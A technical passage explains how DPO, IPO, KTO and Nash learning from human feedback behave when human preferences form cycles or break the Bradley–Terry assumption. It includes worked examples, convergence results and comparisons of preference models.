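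A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be large. If C's reference probability is $e^{-100}$, a policy that produces C 99% of the time has a KL penalty of about 9.9 at $\beta=0.1$. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this penalty outweighs any possible gain. The DPO loss includes no such penalty because it never evaluates C.

KTO's loss depends on each response's own reward, not only on gaps between rewards, so moving probability away from a well-liked response generally raises the loss. But training on undesirable labels lowers the probability of the rated responses without indicating what should replace them, so a dataset of mostly thumbs-down can still move probability to responses that nobody has judged.

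RLHF with a separate reward model needs weaker coverage because it samples from the policy during training and penalises divergence from the reference policy on those samples. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$, so the coverage condition has to hold only for policies within that limit. The limit can still be loose. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is 20, which allows a response to become 485 million times as likely as under the reference policy.

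Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. It samples responses from the policy during training to estimate the KL divergence, but needs no new human labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. It still did worse than PPO had in earlier work with a similar set-up.

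Whether probability moves to good or bad unseen responses depends on how the model generalises. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, Song and colleagues trained DPO on comparisons among only 50 of them. The probability of the best response rose even though it was not among those 50, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. When they gave each response its own parameter, so that nothing learned about one applied to another, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

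## What do DPO, IPO and KTO return when preferences form a cycle?

Data can contain a cycle even without errors or imbalance. For example, pooling the votes of three consistent people creates one if their rankings are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Collecting more labels from the same people only adds evidence of the cycle.

One person's preferences can form a cycle in the same way. Suppose a reader compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever is better on two of the three criteria. If the order is A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on clarity and C > A > B on brevity, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, credit Kenneth May with observing in 1954 that preferences based on several features are often intransitive. May asked 62 students to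 choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and the choices of 17 students formed a cycle.

In 1969, Tversky produced cycles in another way, using gambles. When two gambles had similar chances of winning, people tended to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. When the chances were far apart, they took the safer gamble. If the prizes rose and the chances fell in small steps, people could therefore prefer each gamble to the one before it but prefer the first to the last. May and Tversky both chose options likely to produce cycles, so we can't infer from their results how often people's preferences form cycles when they compare chatbot responses.

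### How often do cycles occur?

Most preference datasets can't be used to test how DPO, IPO and KTO handle cycles. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with two per prompt can't contain one. Having an annotator rank a longer list doesn't help, because a ranking puts the responses in a single order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

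Researchers who need cycles therefore tend to build them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples made from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer, a dataset that scores each response on several attributes. Comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen attribute produced 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 sets with a clear order. Because the cycles in both papers were constructed, these counts don't measure how often cycles occur naturally.

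Better figures exist for language models that act as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports intransitive judgements in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, another preference dataset, and finds that GPT-4o cycles less than a smaller Llama model. Asking a judge to reason step by step before comparing two responses made it more accurate but also more intransitive. Better prompts may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) cites an earlier attempt in which six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

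These rates depend on how researchers count intransitive preferences. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B and B to C. A simple count marks this as equally intransitive whether the judge prefers A to C 49% of the time or never, although 49% is almost a tie. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore adds a measure of how far the judge's probabilities are from a transitive pattern.

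Mistakes could also account for the rates. If a judge has a consistent ranking but gets each comparison wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, three responses form a cycle with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. An error rate of 2% would produce cycles in 2% of triples, and an error rate of about 12% would produce them in 10.8%. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

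*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) treats most cycles as noise, because removing them improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. This is weak evidence, since a method that ranks responses should do better on data that are consistent with a ranking, whatever caused the cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's own choices may form cycles because the model switches between several coherent orderings. Pooling its answers can then create a cycle, just as pooling three people's votes can. If so, deleting the cycles would remove information about those orderings.

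### Cycles multiply with the number of responses

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if no pair is tied, a reward function can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle. The reward only has to be higher for the response the majority prefers in each pair, which is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model's. If there is no cycle, we can rank the responses and give higher-ranked ones higher rewards. A cycle rules out every reward function, for the same reason that Bradley–Terry can't represent a cycle.

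They then estimate how likely a cycle is. In their simulation of how a population might split among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the splits produced a cycle. For more responses, they first assume that people rank independently and that all rankings are equally likely. With $n$ responses and at least three people, the probability of a cycle is then at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

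The exponential is easy to derive for three people. Their rankings of three responses can combine in 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18. If we divide a larger set of $n$ responses into separate groups of three, the groups' orders are independent, so the probability that none of them cycles is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. The probability of at least one cycle is at least 43% with 30 responses and at least 84% with 99.

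If all rankings were equally likely, people would have no shared idea of quality, so Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A person fills each place in the ranking by drawing from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of responses grows, and the bound's constants now depend on those limits and on the number of people.

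Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods can't fully capture human preferences, but under the Luce model this applies only to the majority votes of a limited panel. In that model, a random person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the weights all differ, the majority votes on a fixed set of responses come to rank them by weight as the panel grows, and the cycles disappear.

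The theorem also counts a cycle anywhere in the set, including among responses nobody would want the model to give. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them.

### One cycle, three objectives

Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. Suppose also that 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, and that annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

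The best Bradley–Terry fit has rewards of about 0.42 for A, −0.42 for B and 0 for C. It predicts that 70% of people prefer A to B, but 90% actually do. It also predicts that 60% prefer C to B and 60% prefer A to C, so it gets the majority wrong on two of the three pairs. The following table shows what each objective does with these preferences.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 65% | 35% | 50% |
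| Bradley–Terry reward | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0 |
| DPO policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98.5% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| IPO policy, $\tau = 0.1$ | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| IPO policy, $\tau = 0.025$ | 98.2% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| KTO's pressure at the start | up | down | none |

The DPO policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is about 65 for A. IPO averages the targets set by individual labels, so at $\tau = 0.1$ the target gaps are 4 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A. The first two gaps would put A ahead of C by 5, which contradicts the third. The least-squares fit gives A, B and C implied rewards of 1, −1 and 0, up to a constant. As with two responses, most of the difference between IPO and DPO disappears at $\tau = \beta/4$.

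The KTO result is our own calculation. Splitting each comparison into a desirable and an undesirable example labels A desirable 65% of the time, B 35% and C 50%. With equal class weights, KTO therefore raises A's probability and lowers B's. C's labels cancel out, but C still loses probability as A gains it. If each response has its own parameter, the updates keep moving the policy towards always giving A.

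As in the two-response counterexample, KTO's stated loss has a slightly different minimum, and the updates move past it. The loss is lowest when the policy gives A 78% of the time, C 22% and B never. C's labels cancel, so giving C occasionally does not itself increase the loss.

All three objectives favour A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. A policy that always gave C would beat the DPO policy in 60% of comparisons and the IPO policy at $\tau = 0.1$ in 56%. Nash learning from human feedback, which the next section covers, would give C two thirds of the time. Ranking A first is still defensible, since A wins by far the largest margin and loses by a small one.

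In an even cycle, where the majority is the same size on all three pairs, every response wins half its comparisons. DPO and IPO therefore return the reference policy. KTO also leaves the policy unchanged, because its labels cancel for every response. A developer who saw no change after training could not tell whether preferences formed such a cycle or were absent.

### Why A comes first

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain the pattern with a theorem about what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion she used. Their Theorem 3.1 states that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and rewards that can be set independently for each response.

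Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that also covers uneven sampling, as long as both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution $D$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of response $y$ is

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero, so the model's predicted average win rate for $y$ equals the actual average, which is the Borda score of $y$. The predicted rate rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. In the example, the model predicts that A wins 70% of the time against B and 60% against C. The true rates are 90% and 40%, and both pairs average 65%.

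DPO's changes to the reference policy follow the same order, and IPO uses the Borda scores directly. Neither objective checks who wins a particular contest, so A's large win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C. (Whether a high Borda score means high average utility is a separate question.)

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, so it also depends on how pairs are sampled. The table uses the same preferences as the example and varies only how often developers draw each response for comparison. Two draws of the same response count as a tie.

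| Chance of drawing A, B, C | Borda scores of A, B, C | DPO's top response, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO's top response, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | A (98.5%) | A (66.5%) |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.495, 0.365, 0.535 | C (83%) | C (54%) |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.46, 0.54, 0.50 | B (81%) | B (47%) |

A ranks first only if it is often compared with B. C ranks first when B is rare, and B ranks first when most opponents are C. Any of the three responses can therefore rank first while the preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is independent of the sampling distribution only if the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. A more flexible policy doesn't remove this dependence, unlike in the example by Gopalan and colleagues, where the policy had a single parameter.

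Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the result again. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie and DPO returns the reference policy. The trained policy produces A 33% of the time, compared with 98.5% when the votes are recorded in full.

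Ranking by Borda score can also contradict majority preferences when there is no cycle. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others. But A's win rates add up to 1.02 and B's add up to 1.39, so DPO and IPO both favour B.

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every case. A suitable distribution exists for any particular set of preferences, but choosing it requires some knowledge of those preferences. The sampling distribution cannot change IPO's ranking when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins.

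### Training again on fresh comparisons

Developers often run preference learning in rounds, using the current policy to generate some of the responses for the next round. The sampling distribution therefore changes every round, and when preferences form a cycle, the favoured response can change too.

Chen and colleagues analyse this for IPO. In each round, a share $\lambda$ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution. The reference policy is also a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on the current policy. If $g_t(y)$ is the Borda score of $y$ in round $t$, the next policy is

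$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g_t(y)}{\tau}\right).$$

Take an even cycle in which each majority is $\tfrac12 + a$, and let the original reference policy and the fixed sampling distribution both be even. The even policy then reproduces itself from round to round. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1.$$

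Any policy that starts close to it but not exactly on it then oscillates and never settles. The table shows an original calculation for two-to-one majorities, with $\tau = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. The left side of the condition is 3.7.

| Round | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 32 | 23 | 45 |
| 3 | 14 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 61 | 9 |
| 5 | 87 | 8 | 6 |
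| 6 | 7 | 0.4 | 92 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 93 | 7 |
| 8 | 93 | 7 | 0.2 |

By round 5 the policy mostly produces A. Most of the new comparisons are then against A, so C, which beats A, gets the highest score and replaces it. B replaces C in the next round, and A replaces B in the round after that. Users would see the model's style change completely with every release, even though their preferences had stayed the same.

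Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point and for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert < 1.$$

The norm measures how far the whole table of preference probabilities is from even splits, and for the even cycle it is $\sqrt3\,a$. With two-to-one majorities, $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the policy is sure to settle if $\tau$ is above 0.144 and oscillates if $\tau$ is below 0.096. Between these values, neither theorem applies.

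A developer can therefore stabilise training by regularising more strongly, keeping more of the original reference policy, or taking fewer samples from the current policy. Replacing the reference policy with the current one in every round ($\alpha = 1$) makes the even policy unstable whenever any samples come from the current policy. These changes also limit how far training can move the policy when the preferences contain no cycle.

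Chen and colleagues report that DPO behaves in qualitatively the same way. Near the even policy, DPO responds to a small change in sampling as IPO would with $\tau = \beta/4$. By that calculation, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed reference policy becomes unstable on a two-to-one cycle once more than about 26% of the sampled responses come from the current policy.

Their experiments applied the IPO formula to each of the preference tables built from HelpSteer for 3,000 rounds. On the cyclic tables, the oscillations grew on average with both $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\tau$, but varied widely between tables. On the strongly transitive tables, the same settings concentrated the policy on the top response. The experiments trained no language models, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often deployed models oscillate. Real training runs add label noise, shared parameters and a limited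 number of steps, and developers may change the annotators or prompts between rounds.

### DPO without the Bradley–Terry assumption

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how much DPO loses when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry. For three responses, they add up the log-odds of the preferences around the triangle. Under Bradley–Terry each log-odds is a difference of rewards, so the sum is zero. In the worked example it is

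$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 3.01.$$

They call this sum the curl. The *triangle-curl* is the average squared curl over three independently drawn responses, and it is zero exactly when the preferences fit Bradley–Terry. It is always positive when preferences form a cycle, but it can also be positive when they have a consistent order. If 60% of people preferred A to C rather than C to A, the cycle would disappear, but the curl would still be 2.20.

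The theorem bounds DPO's *excess risk*, which is the gap between its average loss and the lowest loss that any predictor of preferences could reach, including predictors that don't assign each response a reward. Given enough network capacity, the smallest excess risk that DPO can achieve is at most the triangle-curl divided by 24, plus an arbitrarily small error. If all the true and predicted preferences stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess risk is also at least $\delta^2/6$ times the triangle-curl, however large the network is.

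In the example, the triangle-curl is 2.01, because two draws in nine produce three different responses. The best fit has an actual excess risk of 0.064, between a lower bound of about 0.003 and an upper bound of 0.084. The upper bound is fairly close to the actual value, while the lower bound mainly establishes that the error can't be zero.

Wills and colleagues extend the upper bound to a finite dataset. The extended bound has separate terms for the network's limited capacity, the triangle-curl and sampling error. A larger network reduces the capacity term and more comparisons reduce the sampling term, but neither affects the triangle-curl term. The result assumes that training finds the best fit to the data, that the network's rewards have a fixed limit and that no preference is unanimous.

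They also bound the policy's accuracy, meaning how often training raises the probability of the response a person preferred relative to the other response. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess risk}}$. In the example, DPO's ranking agrees with 57% of individual choices between different responses, while following the majority on every pair would agree with 70%.

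Wills and colleagues note that even a perfect score on this measure would not guarantee better responses, because the score reflects only changes in the ratio between two probabilities.

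## Can an objective do without the assumption of transitivity?

An objective that doesn't assume transitivity has to work with the preferences themselves, because it can't reduce each response to a single reward as DPO, IPO and KTO do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF) uses preferences directly by treating training as a contest between two policies.

### A game between two policies

Suppose two players each choose a policy, and a randomly chosen person compares a response from one with a response from the other. The first player's payoff is the chance that the person prefers the first player's response:

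$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The second player's payoff is one minus this. NLHF looks for the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Such a policy always exists if the number of possible responses is finite. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a game of this kind, where players may randomise, the best payoff a player can guarantee is the same whether she chooses before or after her opponent. Call this payoff $v$. The two players have the same options, so each can guarantee $v$, and their payoffs add up to 1. Therefore $v = \tfrac12$. A policy $\pi^*$ that guarantees this payoff wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

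*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) derives the same policy from voting theory, where it is called the minimax winner or maximal lottery.

### The equilibrium of the running cycle

In the running example, 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. When three responses form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Measured from an even split, the margins are 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. The equilibrium therefore gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. To check this, we can work out how often each response beats that mixture:

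$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac16(0.5) + \tfrac16(0.9) + \tfrac23(0.4) = 0.5\\
\text{B:}\quad & \tfrac16(0.1) + \tfrac16(0.5) + \tfrac23(0.6) = 0.5\\
\text{C:}\quad & \tfrac16(0.6) + \tfrac16(0.4) + \tfrac23(0.5) = 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

Each response wins exactly half the time, so any policy that mixes them does too.

Unlike the DPO and IPO solutions, the equilibrium depends only on the three preference probabilities, so sampling affects only how accurately developers can estimate those probabilities.

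The guarantee concerns the worst opponent, so another policy can do better against a weak one. A policy that always gives A beats the even reference policy 60% of the time, while the equilibrium policy beats the reference 50% of the time. A developer who measured progress by win rate against the starting model would conclude that NLHF had made no improvement.

### When one response beats all the others

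Without a KL penalty, NLHF always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose a majority prefers A to each alternative. Then A wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes gives another response, so always giving A is the only equilibrium. In the earlier example, where 51% prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C, NLHF gives only A, while DPO and IPO favour B.

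Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. When there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. It can't mix only two, because a majority would prefer one of them to the other, and always giving that one would beat the mixture.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists when each member of a panel ranks $n$ responses at random under the Luce model. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for a panel of three and like $n^{-1}$ for any even panel of at least four. They conclude that NLHF is likely to preserve minority preferences. Like their result on cycles, this applies to panels of a fixed size. If the responses' Luce weights differ, a large enough panel will almost always have a Condorcet winner.

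### Adding the KL penalty

To keep the policy close to the reference policy, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* changes the first player's payoff to

$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and proves that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\tau}\right).$$

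IPO has the same formula, except that it scores each response against a fixed sampling distribution instead of the policy itself. With only two responses, NLHF and IPO return the same policy, because if a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, A's win rate exceeds B's by $p-\tfrac12$ against any mixture of the two. When preferences form a cycle, the two methods return different policies. The table gives the NLHF equilibrium for the running example with an even reference policy.

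| $\tau$ | A | B | C | Highest win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 29.9% | 33.7% | 58.6% (always A) |
| 0.1 | 38.7% | 12.9% | 48.4% | 52.6% (always C) |
| 0.025 | 23.5% | 12.5% | 64.0% | 51.1% (always C) |
| No penalty | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 50% |

At $\tau = 0.1$, C is the most likely response, whereas under IPO it is A. The last column shows that, with the penalty, another policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. Its win rate is above one half by at most $\tau$ times the amount by which its KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds the equilibrium's.

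If the choice of policies is restricted, the policy with the highest average reward can also lose to another one more often than it wins, even when preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three responses, D, E and F, whose rewards are 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. Suppose the policy has to give D exactly twice as often as E. The highest average reward is then 0.73, from giving D two thirds of the time and E one third. Always giving F also meets the constraint and averages a lower reward, 0.69, but people prefer F to that mixture 50.5% of the time.

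### Self-play and the average policy

The equilibrium formula has the unknown policy on both sides, so training has to approach it step by step. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), uses one policy in both roles:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a person or a preference model compare them in pairs.
3. Give each response a reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins.
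4. Take a small reinforcement-learning step towards higher reward, then repeat with the new policy.

For a single prompt, the exact update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

The convergence proof covers any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Let $g_T$ be the gap that remains after $T$ rounds. In self-play, each policy faces itself and gets exactly one half, so for every fixed policy $q$,

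$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(q\succ\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac12 + g_T.$$

The left side is how often $q$ beats an opponent that picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each response, so no policy can beat this average policy by more than $g_T$. With a suitable step size, this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Swamy and colleagues prove a rate of roughly $1/T$ when one policy beats all the others by a wider margin than the others beat each other.

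The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which may never settle. In the running cycle, each response ties with the equilibrium $\pi^*$. A short calculation then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[e^{\eta\,(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\frac12)}\Big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

so an exact update never brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. Instead the policy circles outwards, favouring A, then C, then B. Its average can still approach the equilibrium if the steps are small enough.

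Swamy and colleagues saw this kind of circling when they trained a simulated four-legged robot on a circular preference, in which each position loses to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The equilibrium spreads the robot's final positions evenly around a circle. During training the robot swept round the circle repeatedly, so it matched the equilibrium only on average. Using a language model's average policy would require storing many copies of the model. The practical version of SPO keeps only the policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

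### Nash mirror descent and the last policy

Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD), the main algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the last policy converge by changing the opponent. Each round has three steps:

1. Build an opponent $\tilde\pi_t$ by mixing the current policy with the reference policy: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Find the probability that each response beats this opponent.
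3. Update from the opponent: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$.

Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the policy in round $t$. The proof shows that

$$D_{t+1} \le (1-\eta\tau)\,D_t + 2\eta^2.$$

Mixing in the reference policy shrinks the distance by the factor $1-\eta\tau$. The contest itself can't increase it, because the equilibrium scores at least one half against any opponent in the penalised game. The last term bounds the error from taking steps of finite size. If the step size falls over time as $2/(\tau(t+2))$, then

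$$D_T \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds with $\tau=0.1$, but only after 128,000 with $\tau=0.025$. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as $\tau$ shrinks and the penalised equilibrium approaches the unpenalised one.

The proof assumes that each response's probability can change independently. For language models, the opponent mixes the two policies' predictions one token at a time, which produces a different distribution from mixing whole responses. The paper leaves the effect of this approximation to future work.

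*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies whose responses share parameters. It proves that the last policy converges with high probability under a simple self-play method equivalent to running IPO online, but it also identifies a possible stability problem. As a remedy, it proposes Nash Prox, which is based on the proximal point method. This method solves a series of easier games, each with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous solution.

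In the 2023 experiments on Nash-MD, models learned to summarise text, and PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the summaries. The best version trained against an opponent that mixed in the reference policy with a weight of 0.125. It beat a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time and also won against all twelve other policies in the comparison. Pure self-play beat the RLHF model only 48.9% of the time, and training against the fixed reference policy only 14.8%. The paper warns that these results don't establish NLHF's superiority, because the two approaches learned from different models of preference and the researchers did not tune the settings thoroughly.

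### Preference models that can represent cycles

NLHF needs a judge that predicts $P(y\succ y')$ without first giving each response a score. The simplest judge is a network that takes both responses as input. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair takes 28 forward passes for 8 responses and 4,950 for 100.

The General Preference Model (GPM) needs to read each response only once. It represents a response as a vector and calculates preferences from pairs of vectors. In the two-dimensional case, each response is a point on a circle at some angle $\theta$, and

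$$P(y_i\succ y_j) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preferences. A response therefore beats any other that is less than 180 degrees behind it. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, and with $\lambda = 0.8$ each majority is two to one. Larger models add up several such circles.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that this model cannot represent some preferences. If a fourth response beats all three in the cycle, it has no place on a single circle, because when three points are evenly spaced, no point is less than 180 degrees ahead of all three. Adding circles helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member.

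Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds an ordinary reward to the GPM score:

$$\log\frac{P(y_i\succ y_j)}{P(y_j\succ y_i)} = \underbrace{r(y_i)-r(y_j)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{v_i^{\top}Wv_j}_{\text{cyclic}},$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the response vectors and $W$ is a matrix that makes the cyclic term change sign when the responses swap places. In the four-response example, the cyclic term is never larger than 0.8, so giving the fourth response an extra reward of 2 ensures that at least 77% of people prefer it to each of the others.

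The cycle in the running example can be split this way. Averaging each response's log-odds gives A, B and C rewards of 0.60, −0.60 and 0. Subtracting the differences between these rewards leaves a cycle with log-odds of 1.00 on every pair. The rewards are the transitive part and account for A's good overall record, while the cyclic part explains why C still beats A.

This split is unique only if the cyclic part averages to zero for every response. To meet this condition, HRC relies on the response vectors being evenly spread, which they may not be after training.

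### Do cyclic models improve trained policies?

Huang and colleagues report that HRC consistently beats Bradley–Terry and GPM models on RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, gaining 1.23% on Gemma-2B-it. They then train a policy by self-play, starting with the transitive part of the preferences and gradually adding the cyclic part. The policy's best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 is 44.75%, and it scores 46.8% on Arena-Hard, another instruction-following benchmark. They report that the policy significantly outperforms those trained by self-play with Bradley–Terry or GPM.

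*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares Bradley–Terry and GPM judges trained on the same data. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results for two self-play algorithms, SPPO and GPO.

| Algorithm and judge size | Length-adjusted win rate, Bradley–Terry (%) | Same, GPM (%) | Average length, Bradley–Terry | Same, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 40.01 | 36.06 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
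| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.55 | 39.45 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.21 | 37.74 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8 billion | 40.37 | 38.98 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

Switching to GPM raised the unadjusted win rate in all four cases, but it also made responses longer and lowered the length-adjusted rate. A preference model that can represent more patterns can also learn more of the data's bias towards length.

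Umer and colleagues' own method, GPRL, reaches 56.51% with the 8-billion-parameter GPM judge, compared with 41.92% for a similar algorithm with a Bradley–Terry judge. But GPRL also scores several dimensions of quality separately and intervenes when one starts to dominate. These changes could explain the gain, so it doesn't show that people's preferences contain cycles or that modelling cycles helps.

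### Should a model answer by lottery?

In the running example, the equilibrium gives B to one user in six, although 90% of people prefer A to B. This seems hard to justify to someone who receives B. The policy includes B because B beats C. Without B, the policy would always give C, since C beats A, and B would then beat that policy 60% of the time. Swamy and colleagues defend randomising because no fixed choice can please everyone, whereas a lottery avoids leaving a large group consistently unhappy. Language models already sample their responses, so they can implement a lottery without any added mechanism.

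This defence works better for matters of taste than for questions where users need consistent answers. It is also weaker when a change in only a few people's preferences would turn a cycle into a clear winner. If the share preferring C to A falls from 51% to 49% and the other preferences stay the same, the probability of A jumps from 20% to 100%.

### Cost and mistakes in the judge

NLHF needs at least two responses per prompt to score either one, whereas a reward model can score a single response. In their robot experiments, Swamy and colleagues avoided generating most of the extra responses by comparing each new attempt with a stored queue of earlier ones. That doesn't work for language models, because a response to one prompt can't be compared with a response to another. GPM and HRC reduce the computation needed to judge responses, but not to generate them.

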